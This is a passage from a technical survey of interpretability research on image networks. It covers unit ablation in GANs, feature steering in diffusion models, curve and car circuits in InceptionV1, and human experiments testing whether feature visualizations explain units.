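In a generator of conference-room images, switching off 20 units chosen for each object erased most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. The effect also depended on the scene, since windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Sometimes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced the window.

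Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. A simpler explanation is that they removed 20 units for every object, which may be too few for objects that appear in most pictures. The dining-room generator had 31 units for tables, and one layer of the living-room generator had 65 for sofas, so removing 20 of those 65 would leave most of them working. Removing more units until each object vanished, then comparing the totals, would help to separate the two explanations.

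A single unit's activation doesn't always show whether a generator has drawn an object. In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matches windows. Bau and colleagues took 800 pictures with large windows and 800 without, and sorted them by whether the unit's highest activation exceeded 8.03. This was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But some pictures had large windows even though the unit was silent, so other units must be able to draw them. Ablating unit 314 would have little or no effect on those pictures, because its activation there is already at or near zero. As with duplicate units in a classifier, a window that remains after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated units play no part in drawing windows.

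### Units that spoil pictures

Some units produce visible flaws. In about ten minutes, a person looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit in layer 4 of one generator and picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious defects. Bau and colleagues then set these units to zero.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a trained classifier's representations to compare the statistics of generated pictures with those of photographs. A lower distance means a closer match.

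| Pictures | Distance from photographs | Raters who found them more realistic than the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 flaw-producing units removed | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units removed | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Removing random units made no difference, so the improvement comes from the choice of units. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short talk version, gives different figures, with a drop from 52.87 to 32.11, or to 52.27 for random units. The proportional improvement is similar, at 39% compared with 37% in the longer version. The 10,000 generated pictures were chosen because they strongly activated the flaw-producing units, so the generator's typical pictures would improve less.

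An automatic method found some of the units picked by hand. For each unit, it took the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 that activated the unit most and calculated their distance from real photographs. Half of the 20 units with the largest distances were also on the hand-picked list.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by a written prompt. The same layers run at every step, so researchers have to choose when to intervene as well as where.

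Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, a paper that Bau co-authored, carried the GAN experiments over to SDXL Turbo, a model that needs only one to four steps. In place of single units they used sparse autoencoder features, 5,120 for each of four blocks of layers. To turn a feature on in part of a picture, they add its direction to the activations there, and to turn it off they subtract it:

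$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the block's change at position $(i,j)$, $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is the direction of feature $\rho$, and $A_{ij}$ sets the strength at each position, with negative values turning the feature off. Training the features doesn't require segmentation, which GAN dissection needs to match units to concepts.

To compare features with units, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. They outlined the animal in each, then subtracted some of the features inside one outline and added features from the other. A good edit moves the picture towards the second prompt while changing little else. Features did better than units in eight of nine kinds of edit, including changes to colour, material and background. Simply transplanting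 all the activations inside the outline was also highly effective, which means that much of the effect doesn't depend on finding the right features.

The exception was deleting an object, which often moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing, presumably because the prompt still mentioned it and the edit affected only one area. A GAN that generates church scenes has no prompt, so nothing outside the network specifies that the picture should include a tree.

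### When to intervene

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, tested how the timing of feature suppression affects FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that generates a picture in four steps. Suppressing the "cat" features in the part of the network that processes the prompt removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps, but from none when done in the last two. This seems to be because the prompt loses influence as the picture takes shape. Across 20 image features they traced, the text accounted for 89.9% of the influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. In another model, SD3.5-medium, the text's share fell more slowly and was still about 36% at the last step.

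Distilled diffusion models, which are trained to work in fewer steps, produce less varied pictures than the models they come from. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that using the original model for only the first step, then switching to the distilled one, restored the variety.

The 2025 experiments in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* also examined timing, using features to try to place a bee, a book or a dog in a chosen quarter of the picture at early, middle and late stages of generation.

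### Features that hold others back

GAN dissection looked for units that produce an object. Mazur and colleagues also found features that suppress an object. A feature active on the word "dog" had negative connections to features for cats, which suggested that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this with interventions on prompts for dogs, and had people judge the pictures without knowing which intervention had been used.

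Reversing the suppressing feature alone never produced a cat in 36 pictures. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of the 36 but produced only one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The intervention strengths also differed between conditions, so the test doesn't fully isolate the suppressor's effect, but it suggests that removing an object and replacing it are separate operations.

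They also tried to stop the model from drawing objects in their usual colour when the prompt asks for another, such as a red stop sign instead of a white one. Every edit suppressed the same feature for red, and some also suppressed three companion features, selected in different ways. Each row of the table covers 240 pictures.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour appears | Object destroyed |
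|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three traced as causes of it | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference between the last two rows in the first column is not statistically significant. The traced features did less damage to the objects, although for one prompt, a blue strawberry, the strawberry was missing from all 30 pictures. Suppressing a strawberry's redness seems to remove part of what makes it a strawberry. The church generator's tree units were more separable, since removing them left the buildings intact.

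### Ablating units in diffusion transformers

Researchers still study single units. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) ranked the units in each layer of five text-to-image transformers by the size of their average activation. Setting a few of the highest-ranked units to zero at every layer and step made the pictures much worse and less faithful to the prompt. Zeroing the same number of the lowest-ranked units had little effect.

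This comparison has the same weakness as zeroing units in classifiers. Zeroing a unit with a very large activation disturbs the network far more than zeroing one that is already near zero, whatever either unit represents. Turri and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They generated two pictures from the same noise with different prompts, and copied the values of the top units from the first into the second. The second picture moved towards the first prompt but kept much of its own content, so these units carry information about the prompt.

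The 12 highest-ranked units in a layer of one model, FLUX.2-klein, together roughly outlined the main subject of the picture, whatever it was, with an average IoU of about 0.5 at best. The 12 lowest-ranked units scored about 0.2. Unlike the tree units, the top units seem to separate the subject from its background rather than each representing one kind of object.

### Reading and erasing concepts

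Other work replaces the fixed list of concepts. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trains a language model to describe the finished picture from activations in Stable Diffusion 3.5 at an early, middle or late step. If a description from an early step is accurate, the activations already contained that information. The paper also steers the pictures, which tests whether the network uses the information that the language model reads. Olson and colleagues instead steer Stable Diffusion by changing sparse autoencoder features in the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers.

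Interventions may not carry over from one generator to another. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained models to place two objects as the prompt described. All the models learned the task almost perfectly, but how the spatial relation reached the picture depended on the text encoder. Switching off the parts that mattered in one model might therefore have little effect in another. The tools also differ between architectures, and *DreamReader* (2026) tries to bring them into one toolkit.

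Redundancy is also a problem when developers try to erase a concept from a diffusion model permanently. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sketches a proof that if an erased model keeps a weak trace of the concept, adding random noise during generation has some chance of bringing it back. The proof assumes that the trace exists and doesn't estimate how large the chance is. The difficulty is the same as with the windows drawn while unit 314 was silent. An object can be missing from the pictures one has checked even though the network can still draw it.

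## What synthetic images and weights show about circuits

Bau and colleagues start from photographs, or from generated pictures that imitate them. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI studied the same kind of network with images made for the purpose, then examined the weights that connect one layer to the next. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. According to their series in the online journal Distill, which began in 2020, the network has around 10,000 units, few enough for a group to study one by one.

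### Making an image that excites a unit

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. Let $a(x)$ be a unit's response to image $x$. The program starts from random noise $x_0$ and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x a$ gives, for each colour value of each pixel, the rate at which the response changes as that value rises. The constant $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose a unit's response is three times the brightness of one pixel minus twice the brightness of its neighbour, so that the gradient is (3, −2). With both pixels at 0.5, the response is 0.5. A step with $\eta$ = 0.1 moves them to 0.8 and 0.3, and the response rises to 1.8. A real unit's response is not a fixed weighted sum, so its gradient changes with the image and the program recomputes it at every step.

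In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly maximised a unit's response over its whole activation map. The same procedure works for a single position in the map or for a class score. For classes, they preferred the raw score to the probability, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to remove evidence for the other classes.

Without further restrictions, the procedure fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit, much like the adversarial alterations that made a network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, but they suspected that pooling and convolutions that skip positions cause these patterns by leaving a checkerboard in the gradient.

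Regularisers are restrictions that keep the search away from such images. Blurring the image at every step removes the fine patterns, but it also weakens real edges. Shifting or rotating the image slightly at random before each step works better, because only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. Another method searches only among images that a generator trained on photographs can produce. Its results look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell whether a detail comes from the unit or the generator.

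Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a program that moved the image randomly at each of 2,560 steps, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. Instead of adjusting single pixels, the program adjusted the strengths of the broad and fine waves that add up to the image (its Fourier transform), scaled so that all had equal energy. It treated colours in a similar way, using correlations between colours that the researchers had measured in the training photographs, so even these synthetic images depend a little on natural ones.

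The choice of regulariser is a compromise. Searching for an image without any restriction produces noise, while restricting the search to dataset photographs reintroduces the correlations between things that happen to appear together in them.

A single optimised image can also mislead. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, the basic procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they multiplied the activation maps of every pair of units in a layer and summed over positions:

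$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} A_i[x,y]\,A_j[x,y]$$

This table $G$ describes which units are active together, and the diversity term penalises images whose tables are similar. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. Photographs confirmed this, and one that excited the unit showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. The diversity term can also put unrelated things, such as eyes, into the images because it pushes them to differ.

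### Ten units that respond to curves

Most researchers accept that early units detect edges, and many doubt claims that units detect faces or cars. Olah and colleagues chose curves because they fall between those two cases. Curves are also easy to draw, and InceptionV1 detects them in layers early enough for a person to follow every connection back to the pixels.

The ten units they studied are in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at a limited range of angles. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that these units really detect curves:

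1. Feature visualization produces curves, even with a diversity term.
2. ImageNet photographs that excite a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. Drawn curves excite a unit only near its own angle, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
4. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one unit, its response fades and the response of the next unit in the family rises.
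5. The weights leading into the units amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. Later units that use the curve units respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. A network with weights set by hand, using the same method, responds in much the same way.

The photographs needed the most manual work. Many of those that excite unit 379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only the top images might think it detects clocks. Cammarata therefore took photographs from every level of the unit's activation and sorted more than 800 by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited the unit. He sorted them into four groups: a curve at the unit's angle, an imperfect version of one, no curve, and a curve more than 45 degrees away from that angle. The groups separated clearly by activation. Strong responses came from good curves, while curves at opposing angles gave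 the most negative totals before ReLU.

Strong responses are very rare, however. Unit 379 does not respond in 89% of cases, and its responses are usually weak. The group estimated that most images Cammarata would class as curves excite the unit weakly or not at all, so its recall would look poor by the standards that Gale and colleagues applied to object detectors. The group attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and did not publish a precision and recall curve.

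Instead, they weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the unit's average output, since a strong response affects later layers more than a weak one. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The other 45% came from images that Cammarata put in the other two groups, a large share for a unit that supposedly responds only to curves.

To examine that remainder, the group looked at which earlier units caused the response. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight and generated an image from the resulting mixture. In many photographs that had not counted as curves, this revealed a faint one. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge by eye because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. The check explains some of the 45%, but it shows that the network's own earlier units responded as they would to a curve, which is not quite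 the same as showing that the photograph contains one.

### Curves of known angle and radius

Photographs contain almost every kind of curve, but they aren't labelled with each curve's angle or radius. The group therefore drew curves and varied one property at a time. The best drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to the dataset. Tight curves excited the units over a wider range of angles than gentle ones, because a tight curve contains more directions. Changing a curve's colour or fill made little difference.

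The group also replaced the curves with sharp corners. The units responded when one arm of the corner lined up with their preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since in places a tiny change in angle or radius shifted the response by several standard deviations.

The group used radial tuning curves to compare a whole family of units. On these plots, the direction from the centre shows the angle of the drawn curve, and the distance from the centre shows the unit's response in standard deviations. A unit that responds only near one angle makes a single lobe. Curve units in earlier layers also have a weaker lobe 180 degrees from the first, but the ten in mixed3b do not. The ten lobes leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units, which the group calls double curve detectors, respond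 to curves at two very different angles and partly fill these gaps.

The group made four separate claims about the units, and each depends on different evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: the curve itself excites the unit, not something that accompanies it | Feature visualization, and tracing responses to earlier units | An optimised image shows only the strongest response |
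| Generality: many sizes, colours and textures of curve work | Drawn curves | Drawings lack the clutter of photographs |
| Purity: there is no important second trigger | Photographs from every level of activation, sorted by hand | Done in detail for one unit, with 45% of the activation outside the curve groups |
| Family: the units together cover every angle | Rotated photographs and radial tuning curves | Gaps in the circle |

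Olah and colleagues accept that a rare second trigger remains possible. Synthetic inputs are a poor way to find one, because a researcher has to think of the trigger before drawing it.

### The method in the weights

The curve units in mixed3b get their main input from simpler curve and line units in earlier layers. A 5 by 5 grid of weights links each earlier unit to each later one. When both units respond most to the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later unit therefore responds most when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. When the two units respond most to opposing angles, the weights along the curve are negative.

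For example, suppose five positions along an arc have a weight of 2 and the other 20 have a weight of −1. If the earlier unit is 1 at all five arc positions and 0 elsewhere, the sum is 10. If it is 1 at two arc positions and three positions off the arc, the sum is 4 − 3 = 1.

The weight pattern rotates with the angle that the later unit prefers, so a person who understands one grid of weights can understand most of the others. This symmetry reduces the number of connections to understand by a factor of about 50.

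The researchers calculate these grids by multiplying two sets of weights, because InceptionV1 first compresses the earlier layer into fewer units and then applies the 5 by 5 window. They ignore the ReLU between the two steps. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which this kind of shortcut fails. Some units respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A unit two layers earlier excites them through one path and inhibits them through another, so the products of the weights cancel. The earlier unit then appears to have no influence, although it strongly affects them for any particular photograph.

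### Rebuilding the curve units by hand

Someone who understands how the curve units work should be able to build them. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to their account of InceptionV1, without copying its weights. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says the reconstruction has hundreds of units over five layers. It has about 50,000 weights. Small striped patterns combine into rough lines, which form better lines and short curves, and the last layer joins these into full curves.

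The researchers then compared the hand-built units with the originals on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of angles and radii. This is the strongest evidence in the series for a complete account of any unit, because nobody trained the artificial network to match InceptionV1, and a badly mistaken account would probably have produced different responses.

But drawn curves had also helped the group form its account, and the artificial units cope less well than the originals with colours and textures. The test is therefore better evidence of how InceptionV1 could detect a clean curve than of how it detects one in a cluttered photograph. It also leaves out many small weights in the original whose role the researchers do not understand.

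### How the group found the car circuit

The car circuit lies deeper in the network, where units respond to objects and test images are harder to draw. Olah's group used feature visualizations to label units. The visualization for unit 447 in layer mixed4c looked like a car. They then ranked the unit's incoming connections by the size of their weights. Rajaram and colleagues recount that the three largest came from units 237, 373 and 491 in the previous layer, mixed4b, and that the visualizations for these units showed wheels, windows and car bodies.

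Voss and colleagues checked the finding that the weights are laid out with windows above wheels. They treated all the incoming weights at each position as a mixture of units and generated an image for each mixture. The images also showed windows above wheels.

Almost every car in ImageNet has its windows above its wheels, so photographs could hardly have shown whether this arrangement affects the unit's response. A synthetic image with the wheels on top could show this, and so can the weights.

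In the next layer, mixed4d, InceptionV1 has no separate unit for cars. Instead, unit 447 connects strongly to several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them. Labelling these units by their best-matching concept would probably identify them as dog detectors and miss their part in recognising cars.

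The evidence for the car circuit comes from weights and images, but the group intervened on another circuit, which detects dogs' heads. One set of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, over several layers. Each set inhibits the other, and both feed units that respond to a head facing either way. In his talk, Olah reported that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

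### Arguments for synthetic inputs and weights

Olah illustrates the case for synthetic inputs with unit 409 in mixed4b. The photographs that excite it show dogs' heads, but the unit might respond only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as a head, which supports describing the unit as a dog-head detector.

The main advantage of weights is that they do not change with the photographs a researcher chooses. They can also be used to test an explanation, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But researchers usually name the two units a weight connects by looking at images, and if either name is wrong, the interpretation of the weight will be wrong too.

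Olah and colleagues also argue that different networks learn the same circuits. They found curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" in 2020, and it concerns units more than the weights between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the evidence to transformers, describing curve features built from lines at different angles.

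### Large weights and small ones

A weight's size does not show how often the network uses the connection. Rajaram and colleagues tested this on a version of InceptionV1 they had retrained on pictures combining two objects. Disabling the units with the largest weights had a negligible effect on classification, as did disabling random units. Disabling the units that their own method chose from activations on example images had a much larger effect.

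Hamblin and colleagues found the same weakness by keeping connections instead of removing them. For 60 random units in each of several networks, they tried to preserve the unit's responses to 2,000 photographs with as few connections as possible. Choosing connections by weight size worked less well than choosing them by their measured influence on the unit.

They also criticise the car circuit. A diagram with three connections leaves out all the others that lead into unit 447, and doesn't show how much of the unit's response would remain without them. It also doesn't explain how the network builds the wheel unit. The three units do seem well chosen, since Rajaram and colleagues' automatic method found the same ones from photographs of cars.

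Voss and colleagues concede that they usually inspect only the largest weights and do not know how much the many small ones matter. Polysemantic units make the weights even harder to interpret. Unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single grid of weights represents 25 possible connections that nobody can read separately.

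The work is also slow, and the group spent months on curve units that they had expected to take a week. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers, so most of the gaps were in the later ones. The researchers picked which circuits to publish as examples, and Distill described the series as "early stage exploratory research". Curves are unusually easy to study because they are simple to draw and their weights have a symmetry that few objects share. Success with ten curve units is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of units that nobody has managed to describe.

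### Curve features that single units hide

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from InceptionV1's first layers, using ImageNet photographs. Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of each feature's activation, made feature visualizations, and repeated the group's test with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at angles that fell between those of the known units. The family of ten units had looked incomplete partly because the network represents some angles only through mixtures of units.

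Unit 359, one of the double curve detectors, separated mainly into three features. Two each responded to curves at one angle, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was an error by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double feature grew weaker and the two single ones grew stronger. This supports the suspicion and suggests that unit 359 is a case of superposition rather than a unit with a special purpose.

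Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with 5 by 5 windows. When Gorton trained another autoencoder on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely within that branch. The features most concentrated there, many of them for curves, had about 80% of their positive weight in it. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also gives examples of features spread across layers. Separate features may still divide the subject too finely, since the single block that Fel and colleagues found responds to curves at every angle.

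Researchers can still read weights when the things they connect are mixtures of units. If $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$ are the directions of two features in neighbouring layers, and $W$ holds the weights between all the units of those layers, the weight between the features is

$$w = \mathbf{n}_1 W \mathbf{n}_2^{T}$$

In a convolutional network, this gives one number for each relative position, so the result is again a small grid. However, the directions come from an autoencoder trained on photographs, and different photographs could produce different directions. Reading circuits between such features therefore loses some of the independence from a dataset that made weights attractive.

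## Experiments that compare natural and synthetic images

Olah's group named many units from feature visualizations and then used those names to interpret circuits. This works only if people can tell from a visualization what the unit responds to. Judy Borowski and others at the University of Tübingen tested this with methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people judge controlled stimuli.

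### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs and picked the one that excited a given unit of InceptionV1 more strongly. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. Participants had reference images on either side as clues. In the main condition, nine of these excited the unit strongly and nine drove its response as low as possible. The references were either photographs or feature visualizations made by Olah's method. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

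Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units from nine layers. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised when the photographs did better than the synthetic images. Without references, participants scored close to 50%. The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied the number and kind of references.

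| Experiment | References shown | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second | nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second | one strong | 73% | 65% |

The two experiments used different units and mostly different kinds of people. The result for photographs hardly changed, but the result for synthetic images fell by ten points, so the 82% may slightly overstate how well feature visualization works.

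In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. When they answered correctly, they chose the highest confidence rating much more often and responded about 3.7 seconds faster. The second experiment had 10 experts and 13 non-experts, and the two groups did about equally well.

Critics of feature visualization suspect that researchers publish only the clearest pictures. To test this, the first experiment included nine units picked by hand because they looked interpretable. Participants did slightly better on these units, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the two kinds of reference (p = 0.035). With only nine such units, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

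Some units were much easier with one kind of reference than with the other. For a unit in layer mixed4d, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with photographs and four with synthetic images. For a unit in mixed5b, the counts were reversed. Photographs were not better for every unit, although ten answers per unit is a small sample.

### How the test favours photographs

In this test, the correct answer and the natural references were always photographs that strongly activated the unit. In the main condition, they came from the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, all of these might show similar dogs in similar poses. A participant can then match them by breed, colour or background without knowing which of these the unit responds to. A participant given synthetic references has to work out what an odd-looking picture has in common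 with an ordinary photograph.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images, and that supporters of feature visualization count its freedom from the dataset as an advantage. The reply is fair if the aim is to predict responses to photographs, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the participant has found the cause. For example, someone who thought that a wheel unit responded to the road under the wheels would still pick the right photograph nearly every time.

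Synthetic images almost always excited the units about ten times as much as the photographs did, putting them in a state that ordinary images never produce. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) concluded more generally in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be a reliable guide to how a network processes natural images.

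### Covering part of a photograph

The first test could not check the main claim for feature visualization, which is that it shows what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test of this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that a person who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how a change to the image will affect that response.

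Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. Of all possible positions, the square was placed where it lowered the unit's response the most in one copy and the least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible.

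The test covered 18 units, two from each of nine layers. Fifty paid online participants worked in each of five conditions:

- nine feature visualizations
- the nine photographs that excited the unit most
- five photographs and four feature visualizations
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no references

Participants were right 60% of the time with no references, about 68% with feature visualizations, and 66% or 67% with each of the other three kinds of reference. All four kinds were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

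Participants did fairly well without references because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the version in which the main object stays visible would give 63%, as would always choosing the one in which the square hides the plainer area. Participants with references scored only about 4 or 5 points higher than either rule would. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so careless answers don't seem to explain the low scores.

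Participants also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement beyond chance was at most 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was relatively low among people who saw feature visualizations, perhaps because they read the unfamiliar pictures differently. Among the simple rules, one based on a model of where people look in a photograph matched participants' choices best, so some participants may have been judging which version hid the more eye-catching area.

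This test is fairer to synthetic images than the first one, because photographs can no longer do better simply by resembling the answer. Photographs lost their advantage, but synthetic images didn't gain one, even though their purpose is to show causes. Combining the two kinds, which Olah and colleagues recommend, didn't help.

However, a square that covers a dog's eye will often cover much of its face too, so the test can't distinguish a person who knows that the unit responds to eyes from one who thinks it responds to faces. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part that matters. For some units, the two versions also produced very similar activations, and accuracy tended to be higher where the difference was larger.

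### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used InceptionV1, a network from 2014 for which researchers had tuned feature visualization by hand. Newer, larger networks might be easier to understand because they have more units and could give each concept its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million images with captions. The study collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of them passed its quality checks.

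With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and participants scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks were not easier to interpret. With synthetic references, participants scored lower on more accurate networks.

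Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where the study compared them. The study made no feature visualisations for the transformers, because no generally accepted method existed. For the other networks, it adjusted the main settings automatically, since the usual ones had been chosen for InceptionV1. Synthetic references worked much better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial alterations than for an ordinary ResNet-50, as expected if the optimisation ends in adversarial patterns less often, but photographs were still far more helpful.

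The study also tested two networks with less extreme photographs in the question. The researchers replaced the photographs at the ends of the unit's range with others from the 99th percentile of its activations, and later from the 95th and 85th, but left the references unchanged. At the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic references. Accuracy with photographs continued to fall at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

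This result weakens the case for both kinds of reference. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. Someone who has studied nine of the strongest examples can recognise another of the same sort, but has learned little about the rest of the range. The milder photographs might excite the unit for a different reason, which would make the question unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. That doesn't rule out a second trigger, though. Cammarata sorted photographs for curve unit 379 by hand and found that the mix of images changed with the level of activation.

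### A score without participants

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 in this way would cost around $25,000, and other networks have many more units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $E^{+}$ be the references that excite the unit strongly and $E^{-}$ those that excite it least. For a photograph $q$, the program computes

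$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^{+}) - s(q, E^{-})$$

where $s$ is the average similarity between $q$ and the images in a set. If $q^{+}$ is the photograph that excites the unit more and $q^{-}$ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+}) - \Delta(q^{-})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference in $\Delta$ between the two photographs, and the researchers fitted it to a small share of the human answers. Suppose the right photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so its $\Delta$ is 0.30. The wrong photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so its $\Delta$ is −0.10. The difference is 0.40, and if $\alpha$ is 5, the probability is $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%. A unit's score is the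 average probability over 20 such questions.

The score's correlation with the results from people was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, where noise in the human answers limits the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also tested whether the score could predict results for units that people had not seen before. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks, and recruited 236 participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring units.

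The score let them examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged between about 0.80 and 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, a clearer trend than in the earlier set of nine networks. Most of the difference between networks came from their lowest-scoring units.

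The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy rose. They suspect the network first learns detectors for simple colours and shapes and later replaces them with ones that are harder to interpret.

The average score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units of the untrained network respond to colour. A high score therefore means that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly look alike, which can happen even if the unit has learned nothing useful. An exploratory comparison of a layer's original units with two kinds of sparse autoencoder feature found no systematic difference. Pach and colleagues did measure large gains, but they used a different score and a different network, CLIP.

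All these large comparisons used photographs as references because people had found them more helpful than feature visualizations. The researchers checked that the method also works with feature visualizations, and its scores across networks again matched the human results closely (0.95). They did not use it to compare the two kinds of reference across the 835 networks.

### Answering by elimination

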